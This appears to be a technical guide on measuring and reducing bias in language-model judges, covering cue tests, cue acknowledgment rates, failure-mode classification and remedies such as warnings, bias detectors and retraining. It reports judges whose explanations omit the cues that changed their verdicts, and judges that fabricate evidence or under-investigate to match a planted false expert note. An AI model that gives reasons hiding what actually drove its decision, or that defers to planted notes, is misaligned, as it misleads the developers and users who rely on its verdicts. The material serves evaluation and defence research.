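Three of the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested share the same underlying model. Qwen3.8-27B writes an explanation and then a verdict. Perplexity and Cloudflare each adapted it into a typed decision model, Perplexity Decider and Clef. On the original preference questions, the three judges were about equally accurate:

| Judge | Accuracy without a cue | Excess flip rate under the majority claim |
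|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 6% |
| Perplexity Decider | 75% | 26% |
| Clef | 75% | 27% |

The majority claim changed more than four times as many verdicts in the adapted models as in the original models. The experiment can't show whether the extra training, the missing explanation or the different request format caused this. A developer who compared only accuracy before replacing Qwen3.8-27B with Clef would see a small improvement and miss the much larger bias.

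## Checking whether the judge's explanation reveals the cue

Many judges write a few sentences to justify each verdict. If those sentences reliably mentioned whatever swayed the judge, a developer could find bias by searching existing logs for phrases such as "written by an expert", without sending extra prompts. Someone who doubted a particular verdict could also check it by reading its explanation, whereas a cue test mainly gives rates over many items.

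A cue test can show whether this hope is justified, because it measures separately how far the cue moved the verdicts. Marioriyad and colleagues, in *The Silent Judge*, compare that movement with the *cue acknowledgment rate* (CAR):

CAR = (explanations that mention the cue) / (all explanations).

They report it beside the verdict shift rate, the net change in the judge's choices when two labels trade places.

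### Coding the explanations

The tester first has to decide what counts as mentioning the cue. *The Silent Judge* counts an explanation only if it gives the cue as a reason for the verdict, while the follow-up by Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Who Never Admits*, counts any explicit reference to the cue. An explanation such as "Response 2 comes from an expert but gets the date wrong" would count in the follow-up but not in *The Silent Judge*. Neither paper explains who or what classified the explanations.

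Coders can avoid the ambiguity by recording whether the judge gives the cue as a reason, mentions it but rejects it as a reason, or doesn't mention it. They shouldn't know whether the verdict changed. They should also code some explanations from the original prompts to measure how often they find a cue that wasn't there, since a judge may call a response "more current" because of its content.

A single CAR for all explanations can hide how rarely the judge mentions a cue that changed its verdict. Suppose a cue changes 20 of 100 verdicts, and 20 of the 100 explanations mention it. If 16 of those 20 explanations are for unchanged verdicts, the judge acknowledged the cue in only 4 of the 20 verdicts that changed. The tester should therefore report the CAR separately for changed and unchanged verdicts. A judge that ignores a label has no reason to mention it, although *The Silent Judge* describes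 a faithful judge as one with a low verdict shift rate and a high CAR.

### Labels beside the response

*The Silent Judge* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Sentences after each pair stated who had written each text, or whether it dated from 2025 or 1950. The newer date shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points on ELI5 and 16 points on the stories, and Gemini's by 16 and 4 points.

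The abstract calls acknowledgment "rare", but the results section gives a measured CAR of exactly zero for every judge, dataset and label. This doesn't prove that these judges never mention a label. If none of 200 explanations mentions one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the test to six judges and six families of labels, again with 100 pairs from each dataset. GPT-4o's date shifts are the same in both papers, so they probably come from the same runs and don't count as a replication. The table gives the range across the six judges. A positive shift favours the first label named in the row.

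| Labels | ELI5: shift | ELI5: CAR | Stories: shift | Stories: CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 / in 1950 | 13 to 37 | 0–57% | 9 to 71 | 0–5% |
| Human / language model | 6 to 21 | 0–2% | 7 to 45 | 0–1.5% |
| Educated / uneducated author | 14 to 51 | 2.5–76% | 8 to 74 | 1.5–13% |
| Old / young author | 7 to 21 | 0–8% | 7 to 31 | 0% |
| Male / female author | −5 to 4 | 0% | −6 to 2 | 0% |
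| Black / white author | −3 to 5 | 0–46% | 0 to 8 | 0–4% |

The title overstates the result. On ELI5, the author's education appeared in 76% of Qwen3-235B's explanations and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Labels appeared far less often in both judges' explanations when they compared stories, although the labels still affected their choices. Labels of any kind were rare in the other four judges' explanations.

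A CAR of zero means little on its own, because a label that decides few verdicts should appear in few explanations. The shift gives a minimum to compare it with. If swapping the labels on 100 pairs shifts choices by 30 points, the verdict changed on at least 30 pairs. Because the judge has only two responses to choose from, one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs must differ from the one it would have given without labels. A judge that named every decisive label would therefore do so in at least 30 of its 200 explanations, or 15%. The minimum CAR for such a judge is half the shift, apart from chance variation.

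| Judge and labels | Shift | Minimum CAR | Actual CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, dates, ELI5 | 30 | 15% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, dates, stories | 71 | 35.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, education, stories | 74 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, education, ELI5 | 51 | 25.5% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B, ethnicity, ELI5 | −3 | 1.5% | 46% |

In the first three rows, the explanations don't mention labels that clearly decided verdicts. In the last row, the judge often mentioned a label that had almost no net effect on its choices. Searching the explanations would miss GPT-4o's preference for recent answers and wrongly flag Qwen3-235B for ethnicity bias.

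The prompt partly explains why the judge's reasons didn't reveal the cue. The judge had to choose a response before giving a brief reason. It also had to explain why that response was better, "considering correctness and clarity", which encourages comments on the text rather than its author. The results are good evidence that short reasons in this format don't reveal bias, but weaker evidence about judges that reason before they decide.

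### Why a judge might mention a fake reference

In CALM, Ye and colleagues distinguish *explicit* bias, where the judge states the preference that affects its verdict, from *implicit* bias, where its explanation leaves the preference out. In their example of explicit bias, a judge openly counted references as a merit, although they were fake. In their example of implicit bias, a judge scored an answer higher when the prompt presented it as a refined version, but never mentioned the refinement.

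These are individual cases, and CALM gives no acknowledgment rate to compare with the rates of zero in *The Silent Judge*. Praise for a reference also doesn't prove that the reference determined the verdict. For example, fake citations barely changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts beyond chance, so even frequent praise for citations would be weak evidence of how it decides.

Part of the difference may come from where the cue appears. A judge can list a reference among a response's strengths, along with clarity or detail, because the reference is part of the response. The sentence about the author's age is outside the response, and a judge that cited it would sound like it was admitting prejudice.

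The cue's position in the prompt can't be the whole explanation, however. The labels in *The Judge Who Never Admits* always came after the responses, yet the CAR ranged from 0 to 76%. Brown and colleagues put their false expert note in the system prompt, even further from the work under review, and one of their judges still wrote that it would "defer to the expert's judgment". Another difference is that CALM's judges explained themselves before giving a verdict, while those of Marioriyad and colleagues did so afterwards.

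A tester could separate these influences with four prompts per item. All four make the same claim, for example that an expert wrote the answer, but they vary whether the claim appears in brackets inside the response or as a label after it, and whether the judge gives its reason before or after the verdict. If the CAR depends mainly on the claim's position, then position is a better explanation than the order of reason and verdict.

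### Changing the label while the text stays the same

An explanation can follow a cue even when the verdict doesn't change. To study both effects, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to compare summaries of the same document. The labels said that a language model had written one summary and a traditional program the other. There were five conditions:

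- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** the correct labels.
- **Flip:** the same labels, exchanged.
- **Placebo:** a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- **Reveal-After:** exchanged labels first, then the correct ones after the judge has given its verdict.

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Blind and Truth | The effect of adding labels, including what they say |
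| Truth and Flip | The effect of what the labels say, since both prompts carry labels |
| Blind and Placebo | The effect of an official-looking badge |
| Before and after the reveal | Whether the judge revises its verdict after a correction |
| Explanations for the same verdict in Blind and Flip | Whether the labels change the reasons without changing the choice |

In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries, so that the labels would be the only real difference. The "correct" label on the second summary was therefore also false. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The effects should be larger on such close pairs than on ordinary items.

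The table shows how often each judge preferred the first summary, out of 1,000 comparisons, when it gave a direct verdict with a short explanation:

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

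Under the Truth labels, every judge moved toward the summary labelled as a language model's work. Tapwal and colleagues take this as evidence that the label sways the judge. If it does, exchanging the labels should have moved the judges toward the second summary, but for three of the five it changed nothing. Either the judges responded to the presence of labels rather than their content, or the Flip prompts carried different labels from those described in the method section. The second explanation is possible because Tapwal and colleagues describe the exchanged labels as favouring the second summary in their method section but the first in their results.

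Revealing the correct labels has a similar problem. The judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts after seeing them, but the correction itself probably prompted the change, regardless of what the new labels were. Mistral changed 76%, although in separate runs it had always picked the first summary under both sets of labels. A control that shows the original labels a second time would measure the effect of the correction itself.

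Tapwal and colleagues examined the judges' explanations for items where the verdict was the same in both conditions. A program converted each explanation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checked whether it was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other label. Explanations closer to the favoured label scored 1, and most of the rest scored 0. Mistral averaged about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three judges at most 0.10.

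These scores don't show that the labels shaped the explanations, because the paper gives no score for the Blind explanations, which might lean the same way. For the judges with the highest scores, the placebo badge also produced about as much alignment as the real labels. Holding the verdict fixed is still useful. A tester can do this with human coders, who read the two explanations without knowing which prompt had the label and say which one reads more like a response to the label.

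### Three ways to reach a harmful flip

The judges that Brown and colleagues tested leave a much longer record than a two-sentence reason, because they run tools and comment on the results before they decide. For each harmful flip, Brown and colleagues compared the record of the cued run with that of an uncued run on the same item and assigned one of three failure modes:

| Failure mode | What the cued judge does | Example |
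|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Investigates about as well as before, reaches the same conclusion, then reverses its verdict to match the note | It confirms that all 200 customer records reached the database, then fails the agent because the expert did |
| Fabricated support | Invents evidence or a requirement that supports the note | It confirms that nine files are in the right folders, then claims that the real check looks in another folder |
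| Under-investigation | Searches less well and stops at the first sign that supports the note | It accepts an analysis of 12 invented employees, although the uncued judge had found a table of 300,024 real ones |

Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful flips by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7 (which the paper sometimes calls Opus 4.6). Under-investigation accounted for 11% across these two judges and 23% across all four. The two open models' flips were spread more evenly across the three modes.

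Searching for the word "expert" would catch only some of these flips. In the database example, the judge says it is deferring, but other cases of over-trust are less explicit. One agent had described a museum instrument as a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. The uncued judge accepted the answer for that reason. The cued judge noted the same relationship but called the answer factually incorrect, and its quoted reasoning doesn't mention the expert. Under-investigation is even harder to spot, because a check the judge never considered can't appear in its explanation and only a comparison with the uncued run reveals the omission.

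Brown and colleagues also sorted the helpful flips. The judge ran a decisive new check in 33% of them, reinterpreted evidence it already had in 38%, and simply adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right, in 29%. A correct verdict after a cue therefore doesn't prove that the judge reasoned better.

### How far to trust the classification

A panel of three language models (Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick) assigned the failure modes by majority vote, with Opus 4.7 deciding when all three disagreed. Each model read the task, the cue, the correct outcome and the full records of both runs.

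To check the panel, three people independently classified 97 harmful flips without seeing the panel's answers. They agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The panel matched the human majority on 74% of the flips (kappa 0.53). Opus 4.7 alone did slightly better, at 77%, while DeepSeek-R1 matched on only 34%, about the same as guessing randomly among three options.

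The panel's main error was labelling flips as fabrication when people chose another mode. It chose fabrication 26 times, compared with 9 for the human majority. People classified 71 of the 97 flips (73%) as over-trust. The panel recognised 53 of those 71, so it understated over-trust on this sample. The paper gives this count as 53 of 59, but its other counts add up only with 71.

That doesn't settle whether 67% and 75% are too low, because all 97 flips concerned whether the agent had completed its task, while the two published shares also cover graded qualities such as completeness and robustness. Those qualities have no answer key, so the panel's own opinion served as the ground truth. The panel therefore helped decide which flips were harmful as well as why they had happened. Opus 4.7 also helped classify its own failures.

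The panel had to assign every flip to one of the three modes and could not attribute any to chance. A chance flip after a similar investigation could easily look like over-trust, since the judge has seen the same evidence and reached the opposite verdict. In the instrument example, one of the three uncued runs had also failed the answer, so that flip could have been chance. A tester can measure this error by giving the panel some flips between two uncued runs and presenting the second run as if it had contained the note. If the panel often labels these over-trust too, the label is poor evidence that a judge deferred to the cue.

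## Retesting a judge after trying to reduce the bias

Whether a bias is worth fixing depends on how many verdicts it changes in real use. For training labels, the tester can estimate this as

share of labels moved = share of pairs with the cue × net shift.

Suppose a judge labels 100,000 preference pairs, and in 10% of them exactly one response carries the cue. If the test found a net shift of 15 percentage points toward the cued response, the cue moves 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the labels, or 1,500, all in the same direction. The real number will probably be higher if the pairs are closer calls than the test items.

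Random errors in 5% of the labels would affect 5,000 pairs but could still do less harm, because they only weaken existing preferences and don't train a model to favour the cue. An 80% preference for correct answers, for example, would show up as 77%. Collecting more pairs helps to average out random errors but doesn't reduce the bias.

Training can also make the cue more common. If 5% of responses cite a source and the pairs are formed at random, about 10% of pairs have a citation on one side only. If training raises the share of citing responses to 50%, half of the pairs do, and the cue changes 7.5% of the same judge's labels.

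The calculation is similar for a leaderboard. If one chatbot cites sources in 30% of its answers and its rival never does, a 15-point shift adds 4.5 points to the first chatbot's win rate, which could decide a close contest. For a judge that grades students, the harmful flip rate (the share of correct verdicts that the cue makes wrong) is more useful, because an undeserved pass for one student doesn't make up for an undeserved fail for another.

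### Removing the cue

The most reliable way to reduce the bias is to delete the cue before the judge sees it. This works well for author names and notes from earlier reviews, as long as the script that deletes them catches every version. A filter for "written by an expert" would miss "author: Professor Lee".

Some cues cannot be removed without changing what the judge is supposed to assess. An angry tone is part of the wording, and a real reference may be a good reason to prefer a response. A user who disputes a grade also has to be able to say why.

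Removing context can also turn correct verdicts into wrong ones. In one test by Brown and colleagues, an AI agent claimed that a published list of the director Ari Aster's film picks included *Fanny and Alexander*. The website blocked the judge from reading the list. Without a cue, the judge treated the claim as plausible and passed the agent in two of three runs. When a note said that an expert had found the work incomplete, the judge looked for an archived copy, found that the film wasn't on the list, and failed the agent in all three runs. Brown and colleagues therefore argue that a judge should treat such a note as a reason to check the work, and accept the note only if the judge's own evidence supports it.

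### Warnings, checklists and a second check

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies against their false expert note, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

- **Warning:** one line saying that any earlier review or stated outcome may be unreliable or adversarial, and that the judge should reach its own conclusion.
- **Evidence checklist:** the judge lists the task's requirements, cites something it observed for each, and passes the work only if all of them are supported.
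- **Learned skill:** a page of guidance distilled from the judge's past mistakes.
- **Second check:** another pass, without tools, that overturns a fail verdict if it doesn't cite a specific failure.

The flip rates below are theirs. The last column is calculated for a judge that is right on 75% of items without the note, which is about Sonnet's accuracy. The calculation assumes that the note contradicts every verdict.

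| Remedy | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | 74% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 68% |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | 72% |
| Second check | 16% | 29% | 70% |

With the warning, for example, the judge loses 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 points and gains 0.25 × 12 = 3 points, so its accuracy is 74.25%.

A tester needs both flip rates to judge a remedy. The checklist, for example, slightly lowers the harmful flip rate, but it also prevents so many corrections that accuracy ends up a point lower than with no remedy.

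Brown and colleagues say the remedies reduced helpful flips more than harmful ones. This is true of the warning in percentage points (18 versus 13), but the warning removed a smaller share of the helpful flips (60%) than of the harmful ones (72%). The judge also had three times as many correct verdicts that could flip as wrong ones, so the warning was worthwhile here.

The second check did little to reduce the bias in either direction. It examines only fail verdicts, so it can't catch a false pass, and a judge swayed toward failing the work can usually find a specific fault to cite, such as the agent's use of "huqin" for an erhu.

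A judge that ignored all context would have a rate of zero in both columns and look perfectly robust, but it might also ignore a reference answer or a requirement from the user. To detect this, the tester can add true, easily verified notes, such as "report.csv is missing from the output folder", to items where the judge overlooked the fault. A good judge should check the folder and change its verdict.

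Brown and colleagues consider their bias reductions optimistic because they wrote the warning and the skill knowing that the cue would appeal to authority. In their appendix, they describe the skill as naming no specific cue, but it includes a warning to the judge about the claim "expert already reviewed this", which is almost identical to the test cue.

### A separate bias detector

Another approach is to have a second model review each verdict. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD) for this purpose. It works as follows:

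1. The judge gives a verdict on a prompt that may contain a cue.
2. The detector reads the prompt, the verdict and the name of the judge's model, then writes an analysis and labels the verdict biased or unbiased.
3. If the label is "biased", the judge reads the analysis and decides again.
4. The process repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a set limit.

The researchers trained the detector on 1,670 analyses by a larger model, covering length, position, majority claims and emotional tone. To test the effect of majority claims, they used 500 pairs of chatbot responses and added the claim that 90% of people believed the worse response was better.

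The 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points and consistency by an average of 10.9 points across eight judges. *Consistency* here is the share of items that the judge gets right both with and without the cue, so it differs from the consistency rate for repeated prompts.

Much of the accuracy gain came from the length test, where accuracy rose by 37.2 points. That test was an extreme case, because the correct answer was a bare number and the wrong one included full working. On the majority test, average accuracy rose from 55% to 65%. The weakest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, went from 35% to 54%, and GPT-4o from 52% to 59%.

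Only part of that gain came from undoing the effect of the majority claim. Accuracy on the cued prompts rose by 9.9 points, but consistency rose by only 4.1. The other 5.8 points must have come from items that the judge got wrong even without the claim. The detector may have given the judge useful information about the responses, or it may have pushed verdicts away from the majority's choice, which was always wrong in this test.

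Yang, Bao and colleagues partly address the second possibility with a test set in which the majority was always right. A simpler detector, trained to give only a label, misclassified most of these items, while the full detector, trained on written analyses, remained accurate. This is good evidence that the full detector doesn't treat every majority claim as a sign of bias, but it doesn't show how accurate the judges' final verdicts would have been on those items.

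The gains were smaller on other datasets. The same detector raised average accuracy by about 2 points on each of two outside benchmarks with majority claims added. A larger version, with 14 billion parameters, raised it by 7 and 5 points. Some judges, including GPT-4o, often left a verdict unchanged after the detector flagged it.

### Warnings and self-critique across seven biases

Yin and colleagues tested whether newer judges need a separate detector. They compared the detector RBD-8B with two alternatives, a warning that names the bias and *self-critique*, where the judge reviews its first verdict for that bias and then decides again. They tried each method on three judges and seven biases, with 500 items per bias. The table gives accuracy for the first two tests and, for the third, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped.

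| Test | Judge | No remedy | Warning | RBD-8B | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| | Gemma 4 | 51.0% | 74.8% | 61.8% | 65.6% |
| Claimed majority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 88.4% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| | Gemma 4 | 90.2% | 95.8% | 92.6% | 96.2% |
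| Swapped order | Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 91.8% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| | Gemma 4 | 83.7% | 86.4% | 60.4% | 87.8% |

Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, but the warning worked better against fake authority. Of the 106 items that Claude got wrong in that test, the warning corrected 62 and self-critique corrected 28. When reviewing its verdict, Claude often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

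The warning lowered all three judges' accuracy on a test of fancy formatting by at most 0.8 points, or four items.

RBD-8B lowered accuracy in five of nine combinations involving biases it hadn't been trained on. Yin and colleagues conclude that it doesn't reliably generalise to new biases. But its largest failure was on position bias, which its training covered. With RBD-8B's feedback, Gemma 4 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 60% of items, down from 84%. RBD-8B may therefore have failed partly because these judges differ from the older ones it was trained to correct.

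Yin and colleagues also tried a self-critique prompt that asked Claude about "any systematic bias" without naming one. They call it nearly as effective as naming the bias, which is true for position and emotional tone but not for fake authority or majority claims. For fake authority, it raised accuracy by only 2 points, compared with nearly 6 when the prompt named the bias. For majority claims, it didn't improve accuracy, while naming the bias raised it by 2 points. A developer who doesn't know which cue will appear should therefore expect smaller gains than the headline figures.

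### Retraining the judge

Developers who can train the judge itself can include cues in its training data. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They rewarded it for picking the better response in pairs with misleading cues, then tested it on twelve biases. They also trained a second copy the same way but without the cues. The helpful flip rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the other columns.

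| Version of the judge | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 32% |
| Trained without cues | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 26% |
| Trained with cues | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 47% |

In the control (second row), ordinary training alone reduced the harmful flip rate by 6 points, so the cues in the training data account for only the remaining 10 points.

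In the last row, the judge is more accurate with the misleading cue than without it. If it had learned to ignore cues, the two accuracies should be about the same. In most of these tests, the cue favoured the worse response, so the judge may have learned a new bias in the opposite direction, voting against whichever response the cue favours. A developer who used this judge to label training data might teach a model to avoid citing sources. Testing the cue on the better response as well would show whether the judge learned this bias.

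The remedy's effect on general judging ability also depends on the comparison. On JudgeBench, which tests this ability, the judge trained with cues scored 49.7%, well above the untrained model's 37.1% but below the 53.4% of the judge trained without cues. The comparison with the judge trained without cues is the fair one for a developer who would train the judge anyway.

If a judge returns probabilities, a developer can also correct those without changing the judge itself. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts them using human-labelled pairs, and proves a tighter limit on the remaining bias if the developer names the affected group of items. The method targets biases such as position and length, so a developer would have to test it separately on added claims.

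### How to run the retest

The tester should collect new uncued verdicts from the modified judge. If the remedy is a warning, it should appear in both the original and the cued prompts, so that they still differ only in the cue. The tester should also run the modified judge on the same original prompts more than once, because a longer prompt or a second pass can change how often verdicts vary by chance. If the remedy makes the judge decide twice, a useful control is a second pass with a neutral request to reconsider.

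Suppose a developer writes a warning against one particular expert note and gets these invented results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a cue | 80% | 77% |
| Net shift: original note, for the worse response | +15 | −2 |
| Net shift: original note, for the better response | +5 | −12 |
| Net shift: reworded note, for the worse response | +14 | +8 |
| Net shift: majority claim, for the worse response | +12 | +11 |
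| Wrong verdicts corrected by a true, checkable note | 60% | 20% |

The rows other than the second test show that the judge now votes against the expert, still follows a reworded note, is swayed by a majority almost as easily as before, and has become less accurate and less likely to check useful information. A developer who ran only the second test would miss these results and think the problem was solved.

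The reworded note and the majority claim are *held-out* cues, which the developer didn't use when writing the fix. A retest should hold out both new wordings of the same claim and at least one other family of cue. If the developer revises the fix after seeing the results, those cues are no longer held out, and the next retest needs new ones. If the fix is a trained corrector, the retest must also use items that the corrector hasn't seen.

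The retest should use every item from the first test, not just those where the cue changed the verdict. Retesting only those items would make any remedy look effective, because regression to the mean would lower their flip rate even if the remedy did nothing.

Small improvements also need large tests. Suppose a remedy lowers the net shift from 15 to 10 points by reducing flips toward the cue from 17% to 12%, while 2% of verdicts still move away from it. If the flips before and after the fix are unrelated, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement takes

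n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1675 + 0.13) / 0.05² ≈ 930 items,

where 0.1675 and 0.13 are the variances before and after. Using the same items usually lowers this number, because the same close calls tend to flip both times. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared remedies for style, position and length biases on five judges with 400 items. The significant gains ranged from 4.5 to 11.5 points, while the gains for two of the judges, including GPT-4o, were too small for the test to detect.

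Whenever the judge model or its prompt changes, the tester should retest the judge both with and without the remedy. RBD-8B improved order consistency for all eight judges in its original study but lowered it for the three newer judges in another study, although the two studies defined consistency slightly differently. A new model may also no longer follow the cue, in which case an old warning could make it vote against the response the cue favours.
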